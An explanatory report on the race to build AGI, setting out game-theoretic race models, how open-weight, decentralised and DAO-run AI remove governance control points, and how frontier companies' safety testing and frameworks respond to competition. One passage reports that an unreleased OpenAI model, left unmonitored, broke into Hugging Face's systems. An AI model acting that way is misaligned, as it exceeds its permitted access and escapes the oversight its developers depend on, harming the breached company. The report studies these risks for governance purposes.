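# The Race to Build AGI, and Whether Open and Decentralised AI Is Harder to Govern

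## What the race is, and what governance depends on

The race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a competition among technology companies, and increasingly among governments, to be the first to create AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the frontier developers, the companies or state projects that train models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. AI is also spreading beyond these developers. Anyone can download some very capable models, strangers can pool their computers to train one over the internet, and a group with no company behind it can run one through blockchain code. Racing makes developers less willing to slow down, and the spread of AI may leave fewer people whom a government could ask to slow down.

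Writers define AGI differently. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines it as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that at least equals the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. The paper also notes that a few people think AGI has already arrived. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than AGI, perhaps as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs.

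### A race, a market and an arms race

The contest to build AGI is a race, in which being first matters most, because of the winner-take-all assumption that whoever builds AGI first gains most of the benefit or power and the rest get little. Donald Trump's version, which Rendall and colleagues quote, is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In an ordinary market, by contrast, a firm that releases a good phone a year late can still sell many of them.

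The assumption that the winner takes everything could easily be wrong. Some analysts expect spies to copy any breakthrough before its owner can do much with it. The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to beat. Abraham and colleagues add that a latecomer might profit from the first developer's work. But developers and governments act on what they believe, so the assumption would produce much the same rush even if it were false.

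In an arms race, each side tries to match or exceed its rival's stock of weapons. There is no finishing line, and two countries can stay roughly level for decades. What scholars of international relations call the security dilemma drives these races. One country's efforts to protect itself look like a threat to its neighbour, which then arms in turn. The US-China contest over AI partly resembles an arms race. Governments can count missiles and planes, however, which helped make missile races manageable. AI is much harder to count, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments may well disagree about which is ahead.

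Race dynamics are the pressure on each competitor to move faster, or take more risk, because others might get there first. It pushes developers to cut their safety margin, which is the time, effort and restraint they put into making a system safe beyond what they need to win. For example, a developer might spend three extra months looking for rare and dangerous behaviour that no customer would notice, and a rival who skips that work gains three months. Fixing a chatbot that insults customers doesn't count towards the margin, because a company would do that to protect its sales whether or not it cared about safety.

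Rendall and colleagues argue that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so a race would shorten the time available for safety research and pull money and staff away from it. They think a race would also encourage secrecy. The direct evidence is less complete than the argument. The RAND report mentions that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin pushed the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks, calling this necessary to win the AGI race. This shows pressure for speed, but it doesn't show that safety work suffered, because people can work long hours on safety too.

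Racing may also add to the safety margin. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 urged the United States to compete fiercely, argued that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it to get safety right. His point about leads is reasonable, but it depends on the leader choosing to use its lead this way, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the current US administration would.

### Why rivals speed up even when neither wants to

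Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, has three ideas that explain most of the argument about racing.

A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing course alone. Driving on the left in Britain is one, since a single driver who switched to the right would probably crash. An equilibrium can be stable even if it is bad for everyone in it.

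In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting (breaking ranks) whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had. For example, two shops on the same street would both like to close on Sundays, and neither would lose trade if both did. But if only one opens, it takes the other's customers, so both open.

In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each side does best if both hold back, and each will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. Suppose two friends plan to carry a sofa upstairs. Each is happy to turn up if the other does, but neither wants to turn up alone. Both turning up is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both staying at home.

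The friends need only a reliable phone call to cooperate, but the shopkeepers need a law or a penalty, because each has a reason to break a promise even when the other keeps it.

A common defence of racing to build AGI is that if we don't build it, a rival will, and that would be worse. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, says this argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, and disputes that description. Katzke and Futerman (2025) also reject it for the race to superintelligence. They argue that if superintelligence would bring decisive military power and states care most about survival, a race risks war between great powers and loss of control of the AI itself, so both sides should prefer joint restraint. They call this situation a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game.

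The RAND model is useful here because it allows for either answer. Two countries each choose a careful pace or a fast one that neglects risk. The first to build AGI gets a benefit A and the other gets B. If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first; if one is careful and the other fast, the careful one wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either goes fast, both suffer a cost c, which stands for catastrophe, misuse or war. So a country facing a careful rival can raise its expected benefit by going fast, and the amount of the gain is

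(0.5 − x)(A − B).

If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, mutual care becomes stable, and the game is what RAND calls a coordination game, with two equilibria, as in the sofa example.

Suppose, for illustration, that A is 100, B is 20 and x is one quarter. The gain from going fast is then 20. If the shared danger is 10, each country races whatever the other does. If it is 30, each will hold back provided the other does. If B is instead 80, so that coming second is nearly as good as winning, the gain drops to 5 and even the smaller danger makes restraint stable, so the result depends heavily on the winner-take-all assumption.

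In both versions, a country that expects its rival to go fast should also go fast. This follows from the simplifying assumption that c is the same whether one country is reckless or both are, so the second to speed up adds no further harm. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two reckless programmes might be more dangerous than one. They also conclude that a shared fear of catastrophe will not be enough unless each side can check what the other is doing.

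### From the chip to the user

To inspect, slow or stop an AI project, an authority needs a control point, which is a person, firm, facility or component it can act through. The easiest way to see these control points is to follow a single model from beginning to end.

Training AI takes large amounts of compute, the specialised chips and processing power that AI runs on. A large share of the world's advanced chips are made in Taiwan, and governments can restrict their sale, as the United States does with its export controls. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that the largest training runs were drawing well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households. A data centre that uses that much electricity is difficult to hide, and inspectors can visit it.

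The developer rents or owns the data centre, chooses the training data, and decides how much testing to do and when to release the model. It has directors and an address, so a regulator can question it, fine it or order it to stop. Some laws single out developers by how much computation they use in training, a rough proxy for how capable the model will be.

Training produces a file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. While the developer has the only copy, it can still change or withdraw the model. A hosting service, which may be the developer or a cloud provider, runs the model on its computers and sends answers to users. It can turn customers away, keep records or switch the model off. The law can punish users for misuse, though usually after the harm is done.

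### Four arrangements

With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and people reach the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. All six control points are in place.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Most open models are not decentralised, though people often talk about them that way. One company usually trains the model in its own data centres, as it would a closed one, and then publishes the weights. Until release, a government can deal with that company as with any other, but it cannot recall the copies people download afterwards. Kryś and colleagues note that hardware still limits what people can do with those copies, because running a powerful model for many users takes specialised compute that most people cannot afford and that is mostly in big clusters.

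In decentralised training, many independent parties contribute computers over the internet to train one model. Distributed training differs in that a single operator trains the model across several of its data centres, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, so an inspector has more sites to visit but still only one company to deal with. The purest form of decentralised training is a peer-to-peer network, in which the machines coordinate among themselves, newcomers join without anyone's approval, and the run continues when some machines drop out. Kryś and colleagues liken this design to a blockchain such as Ethereum. When they wrote in 2025, no training network had fully achieved it.

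A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that manages its funds and rules through blockchain programs and the votes of token holders. This structure does little to determine where the group's computers are. A DAO could rent an ordinary data centre, or pay people to modify an open-weight model that a company had trained. But it replaces the company whose board and chief executive a regulator could write to.

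| Control point | Closed model | Open-weight model | Decentralised training | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Present | Present | Present, but weaker if consumer chips are enough | Present |
| Data centre | Present | Present during training | No single site | Depends on whose machines it uses |
| Developer | Present | Present until release | Weaker; absent in a full peer-to-peer network | No company; token holders decide |
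| Weights | Present | Lost at release | Lost if contributors keep or publish copies | Depends on whether it publishes them |
| Hosting service | Present | Weaker: many hosts, or the user's own machine | Depends on how people run the finished model | Depends on who runs the model |
| User | Present | Present, but harder to see | Present, but may be harder to see | Present, but may be harder to see |

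The arrangements can also overlap. A DAO might organise a decentralised training run and then publish the weights, and combining the arrangements in this way would remove far more control points than any one of them alone.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

All of this would be less pressing if AI were improving slowly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon. It records how long skilled people take to complete a large set of tasks, most of them in software, and then estimates the task length at which a given AI model succeeds half the time. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the work in human hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it does not measure how long an AI can work on its own.

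In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year. The rate is probably more reliable than the task lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. It found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in those times could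 shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

Models do best where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, although the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to borderline within a year (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Six models were also tried on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

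AI is already speeding up AI development. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so in this case competition directly reduced what the public could learn about a risk.

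The estimate led some forecasters to shorten their timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect that, unless someone deliberately slows development, AI will reach the point in 2027 where a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Previously, the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029.

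Forecasts like these can change how rivals behave well before anyone knows whether the forecasts are right. Abraham and colleagues also ran their game over many rounds, where AGI could arrive in any round and ordinary AI progress brought some benefit until then. When the benefit of being first outweighs the shared danger, countries hold back only if, in the years before AGI, they gain more from mutual caution than from breaking away. If they expect AGI sooner, they have fewer of those years in which to benefit from caution, and so less reason to hold back.

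## A mathematical model of racing teams

The RAND model gives each country only two choices. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model, in which any number of competitors each choose exactly how careful to be. It first appeared as a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Researchers have since extended or disputed the model in several other models of AI races.

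### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams race to build a powerful AI first. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

Suppose team A has capability 1.5 and chooses safety 0.9, which gives it a score of 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6. Team B has capability 1.2 and chooses safety 0.5, so it scores 0.7 and wins, although A is more capable. The winner's AI works with probability s, the team's chosen safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The chance of disaster is therefore 50% with B as the winner, compared with 10% if A had won.

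If µ is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. If µ is small, the teams have similar capabilities, and the one that skimps most on safety tends to win.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who succeeds when e is 0, but thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1. Enmity has much the same role in this model as the gap between first and second prize has in the RAND model.

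### When no team knows how good it is

Armstrong and colleagues look for the safety levels that form a Nash equilibrium. They begin with teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own. In 2013 they thought this was close to the truth, because organisations knew their staff and money but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

All the teams are then in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, this has a benefit and a drawback.

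- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it, and letting a rival win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The expected benefit is εse/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected cost is ε/n.

In equilibrium the benefit and the cost are equal:

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

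With µ = 2, e = 1 and five teams, a team that starts from complete safety and cuts its safety by 0.1 gains 0.05 and loses 0.02. The loss is small because a team that probably won't win has little reason to worry about the safety of its own AI. Every team therefore makes the cut. The benefit of a further cut shrinks as safety falls, because winning with a dangerous AI is worth less. At a safety level of 0.4 the benefit has also fallen to 0.02, and the teams stop there, with a 60% risk of disaster. With only two teams, the same cut loses a team 0.05, because each has an even chance of winning. That cancels the benefit even at complete safety, so neither team cuts its safety and the risk is zero.

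### When teams know more

Next, suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. The same balance of benefit and cost gives

s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1.

Weak teams take more risks because they would rarely win otherwise, while strong teams can be careful and still have a good chance of winning. With two teams and e = 1, each team's safety level is half its capability. A team with capability 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25, and a team with capability 2 chooses complete safety. The most capable team still wins every time, so a very reckless team wins only if all its rivals are even less capable.

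Finally, suppose everyone knows everyone's capability. Only the top two teams matter now, and the gap between them is Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, letting it win is worth (1 − e)s to the runner-up. The runner-up therefore gains nothing by winning with a safety level below (1 − e)s. The leader can be as safe as it likes, provided that its score still matches what the runner-up would score at that level:

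c₁ − s = c₂ − (1 − e)s, so s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, and so runs a 70% risk of disaster. A leader that is 1 or more ahead can be completely safe.

Averaging over all the capabilities that chance might hand out gives the overall risk. The table shows it for µ = 2.

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
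|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Their own capability | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Everyone's capability | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.45 |

Halving the enmity lowers the risk wherever there was any. Information raises it, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues.

### Why knowledge can be dangerous

A dangerous winner is much more likely when teams know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, because it requires only that the top two teams be close, rather than that every team be weak. For example, two excellent teams with nearly equal capabilities will be reckless if they know how close they are, but careful if they don't.

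The relative difference grows with µ. For two teams with e = 1 and µ of at least 2, the risk is 4/(3µ²) when each team knows only its own capability, and 1/µ − 1/(3µ²) when each knows both teams' capabilities. At µ = 10, the risks are 1.3% and 9.7% respectively.

Public knowledge doesn't always increase the risk, however. If µ and e are both 0.5, the risk with two teams is 67% when each knows both teams' capabilities and 78% when each knows only its own. Capability matters so little in that race that nearly every team takes risks with safety if it doesn't know how capable the others are. If it does know, a team with a clear lead can be more careful.

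Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams should share more knowledge when enmity and µ are both low, and keep it to themselves when either is high. They also point out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement would need. Teams may no longer have this choice, because METR's time horizons and other public tests let developers see roughly how their released models compare. The race has therefore probably moved towards the bottom row of the table, though developers can still hide the models they haven't released.

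### When another team helps

Adding a team never reduces the risk if teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, or know every team's capability. But if each team knows only its own, adding another can make the race safer, because the best of three teams is likely to be stronger than the best of two, and strong teams are careful. With e = 0.5 and µ = 4, a third team lowers the risk from 4.7% to 3.1%. A third team helps only when capability matters enough, which means µ must be above about 2.7 at e = 0.5 and above about 5.1 at e = 1.

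Armstrong and colleagues conclude that it is usually better to encourage teams to merge. Publishing a powerful model's weights probably has the opposite effect to a merger, since it adds teams and also lets them learn more about each other.

### Adding luck

The model assumes that safety precautions always slow a team down. This is too pessimistic for precautions that also improve the product, but those fall outside the safety margin. The assumption that the team with the highest score always wins matters more, because luck in research could let a lower-scoring team win.

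Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. In their version, a state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−md)),

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins about 55% of the time if m is 1, and about 77% if m is 6. If m is very large the leader is certain to win, as in the original model.

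Luck makes the race safer in most cases, because cutting corners no longer guarantees a win. It also changes the result about information. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. They infer that openness is safer early on, when nobody knows what will work, and that secrecy is safer near the end.

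They illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Soviet openness might have prevented the rush. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 set off the space race by showing the Americans that they were narrowly behind. These examples fit the theory, but they provide clearer evidence of faster building than of reduced care.

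Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, the risk goes up. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so it is less cautious.

### Many rounds, and a regulator

A real race goes on for years, and competitors can watch and copy each other. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds in which each team works either safely or unsafely. Unsafe teams are v times as fast as safe ones, but a team that is unsafe throughout has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. As a simple form of regulation, unsafe teams also risk being caught, and they earn nothing in a round when they are. Some teams are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Successful strategies spread by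 imitation in a simulated population of 100.

Suppose the finish is close and the final prize is much larger than anything a team can earn on the way. If every team is unsafe, they reach the prize v times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p. They would all do better by being safe if v(1 − p) is less than 1, which means that

p > 1 − 1/v.

Safety spreads by imitation, however, only if

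p > 1 − 1/(3v).

The 3 is the ratio of an unsafe team's winnings to a safe team's, totalled over one contest against each type of rival. An unsafe team wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against another unsafe one, for a total of 3/2. A safe team wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, for a total of 1/2.

If v is 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, teams behave safely without being told to. Between the two thresholds, all the teams would be better off behaving safely, but they end up behaving unsafely, and Han and colleagues recommend regulation in this middle zone. Below 33%, the researchers find that rules would only lower the teams' average payoff. Having more teams widens the middle zone. When the finish is far away, most teams behave safely even without rules, and the chance of being caught matters more than speed. Rules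 can then make teams more cautious than is good for them.

A regulator should be wary of the advice to leave the low-risk race alone, because Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the racers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to anyone else. A 30% risk may be a good bet for a start-up that would lose only its investment, but not when the result would be a disaster for everybody.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a similar game with volunteers from the online platform Prolific. Each volunteer ran a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. They could see both companies' last moves, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. The researchers set the maximum risk of a setback at 10%, 60% or 90%, and recorded how often players chose the unsafe option.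 As the title indicates, falling behind pushed players towards it.

This result fits the version of the Armstrong model in which weak teams gamble. It fits the public-information version less well, even though the players could see almost everything, because in that version the danger is greatest when the teams are level. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so we can learn little from it about how people behave when their gamble could ruin everyone.

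### A laggard that might catch up

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives one reason why one state being behind could be more dangerous than the rivals being level. In the model, states can deploy a technology now or wait until they have learned to use it more safely. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. But if they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it will gamble on a technology it doesn't yet understand. In that case the danger falls if it catches up, because it no longer needs to gamble.

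So a close race may be safer than an uneven one when two teams are very hostile, the reverse of what Armstrong and colleagues found. The results differ because the 2013 model has only one decision and, unlike this one, doesn't let a team put off deploying its AI until it knows more.

Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can partly undo its own benefit. If the riskiest version becomes a little less risky, states that had been avoiding it may start to use it, much as drivers speed up on an icy road that has just been gritted. This drawback does not arise if states are already using the riskiest version.

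In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) studied a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They found that this bargain can sometimes hold without anyone to enforce it.

### When a shared catastrophe deters nobody

In the RAND model, a large enough shared danger makes restraint stable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for a race already under way.

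Let V be the value of AGI to whoever deploys it first, I the cost of deploying it, and π the probability that it is safe. If it isn't, each side loses D. Assume also that the winner takes everything. Then the two options are worth

- going first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- letting the rival go first: −(1 − π)D.

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out. A country that compares the two will go first whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

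Suppose π is one half, I is 10 and D is 100. Each side deploys once V passes 20, although it should expect a loss unless V is above 120. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, the upper end moves to 1,020 and the lower end stays at 20. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't delay deployment, but makes it more likely that each side deploys at an expected loss.

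The problem gets worse if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a country believes its own AI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40% chance. With D at 100, going first seems to reduce its expected loss by 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment. The country will therefore deploy even if AGI has almost no value in itself.

Tan considers two solutions. One is to make a developer post a deposit, which it would lose if it deployed an AI without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice D to remove the problem completely, and Tan concedes that nobody could pay that when D is the cost of global ruin. The other is to share the gains with the loser, who would need about 45% of them in the example above.

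The cancellation assumes that the rival deploys straight away, with an equally dangerous AI. Only then is waiting worth −(1 − π)D. If both sides could wait, neither would face the catastrophe, and its size would matter again. It would also matter if the rival were going to deploy a year later, because in Tan's own model more research time makes the AI safer. Tan replies that the RAND model describes the choice before a race starts, whereas here the rival is already racing. So the disagreement is largely about whether a developer believes its rival will go ahead regardless.

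Tan expects reliable monitoring to help for a while, since a country that can see its rival is years away from AGI has time to be careful. Near the end of the race, monitoring could set off a sprint, much as public knowledge does in the Armstrong model. He also doubts that a smaller AI accident would slow the race, unless it led governments to change the rewards and penalties. That exception may be the most important part of the prediction, because governments often pass new rules after accidents.

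### Playing the race as a game

Unlike these models, the role-playing game Intelligence Rising lets teams steal a rival's work, negotiate, nationalise a company or start a war. Researchers in Cambridge and Oxford began developing it in the late 2010s. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report on 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

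Players usually form four teams, two representing governments (the United States and China) and two representing technology companies. Each turn, a team takes up to two policy actions it devises itself and divides its research effort among branches of a "technology tree", which eventually leads to an AI that transforms society. Teams choose without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep some moves secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. If a team deploys the final AI, a dice roll, weighted by the safety work done, normally determines whether it is safe.

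When all research was public, the companies nearly always ended up racing. They spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, while often neglecting it themselves. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team a chance to delay for safety, and no team took it. Many of the players knew a good deal about AI risk, and at least 39 games included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to do so. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or to build the AI together, somebody usually cheated.

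The games that ended well nearly always involved coordination, and some involved a pause before AGI. Several teams often reached the final AI in the same turn, so there was no single winner. In those cases, one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad outcome for everyone.

These results do not give the odds of real outcomes. They rely on the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the paper, and who filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They deliberately made AI progress fast, and the rules encouraged secrecy and rewarded power. Players also knew that nobody would die if they rolled badly. A real chief executive might be more careful than a player with an afternoon to finish a game, or less careful with billions of dollars at stake. Most games took place in Britain, the United States or online, so the behaviour of "China" mainly shows what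 those players think China would do.

Role-play is better at revealing moves that a modeller hadn't thought of. In many games, the side that was about to lose attacked the leader by hacking or military force to stop it deploying its AI. These games made Gruetzemacher and colleagues much more worried about war. In the Armstrong model, a team with a large lead can be completely safe and still win, but that is only true if the other teams don't stop it.

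## Company safety commitments under competition

Since 2024, journalists have reported several cases of AI companies spending less time on safety tests than before. Some companies have also reduced their safety commitments. It is harder to show that competition caused these changes, because better tools can shorten tests, and a company may do less about a risk it now considers small.

### Shorter tests

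OpenAI launched the model GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Two months later the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," said one person who knew about the launch. A member of the team responsible for the tests said a week had been enough to complete them, though it wasn't the best way to do it. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners.

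In both accounts, the team had to hurry. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which began the next day.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week with OpenAI's new model o3, whereas testers had six months with GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The newspaper's anonymous sources blamed competitive pressure. METR said publicly that it had tested o3 over a relatively short time before its release. OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient.

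This reply has some merit. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rules for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, requires automated tests for every important new model. Slower "deep dives", such as trials with human experts, follow if an internal safety group asks for them. A week of good automated tests might well find more than a month of manual ones. Testing less often can also allow better tests. Anthropic's equivalent, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), explains in its changelog that the company extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six in 2024 because the old schedule had left too little time for thorough work.

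Some safety questions take a long time to answer, even with good tools. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3 of its safety policy, wrote that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It can no longer use these tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials could provide better evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials end. Fast releases can therefore reduce the safety margin even if nobody cuts a test short.

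### Late reports and quick releases

Developers usually publish the results of their safety tests in a document called a system card or model card. Several of these came late.

| Model | Release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | August 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | April 2025 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | August 2025 |

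Google said its March release was only experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. A late safety report is weak evidence that a company skipped tests, since it may have run them and been slow to write them up. But a late report gives outsiders no chance to object before the public starts using the model. The evidence linking late reports to competition is weaker still, and rests mostly on how many rival models came out in the same months.

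Releases became even more frequent in 2026. Google DeepMind released four Gemini 4 models in the seven weeks to 18 November, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Frequent releases are harmless if each model is a small improvement on the last, because most of the earlier safety work still applies. But at least one of these improvements was fairly large. Gemini 4 Carbon scored nine points more than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's index. Competition probably explains much of the hurry, but we can't tell from the release dates alone how much testing Google did.

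OpenAI had a more serious failure that year, when one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was monitoring the model at the time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated the model's abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). If he is right, OpenAI misjudged the risk, though a company in less of a hurry might have judged it better.

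Later decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic are evidence that competition does not always override safety. OpenAI made closer monitoring compulsory for certain training of its most capable models, although this adds about 20% to the computing power needed, and it paused some training. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). In November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety work could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

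### What happens if a rival is careless

The companies' own rules give more direct evidence about competition, because some of them spell out what a rival's behaviour would change.

Under the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The first version, from 2023, had no such clause.

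The reasoning is plausible. Suppose anyone can already download a model that gives good advice on making a biological weapon. If OpenAI then spends millions stopping its own model from giving the same advice, the world may be hardly any safer.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks compared their risks with those of competitors in some way. They doubt that companies can make this comparison properly. A company would have to know how capable a rival's model is, how good the rival's safeguards are, and whether relaxing its own safeguards would make much difference. Companies often struggle to assess capabilities and safeguards even for their own models. Rivals may also keep some safeguards secret, so a company could easily mistake a careful rival for a careless one.

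Even an accurate comparison can be misleading. Some harms grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe chatbot with a hundred million users adds a lot of risk. Two models with different strengths may also be more dangerous together than either is alone. Small increases in risk also compound. If five companies in turn each accept 10% more risk than the last, the fifth accepts 61% more than the starting level. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline would struggle to persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

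OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival partly addresses this problem. If two companies both made the promise, they could not keep undercutting each other. But a third company that made no such promise could still lead both to lower their protections to just above its own level.

A careless rival could also affect OpenAI's safety decisions without OpenAI announcing anything. When OpenAI's safety group judges whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning similar models from other companies. This is part of the ordinary decision, and the duty to announce a change appears only in the separate clause about competitors.

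OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. It was still using the old capability thresholds on 1 September, when it rated its Astra model "Critical", the highest risk level, for cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). At the end of September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) that developers should have to document a frontier model's safety before continuing certain kinds of training. It was still working on the rules for this.

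Google DeepMind went partly in the opposite direction. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of its own safety protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed this line in September but kept a narrower exception, which allows weaker security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security. This exception is easier to defend, because guarding a model closely achieves little if thieves can download an equally capable one.

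A model reaches Meta's "critical" level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that only matches a rival's dangerous model might not count.

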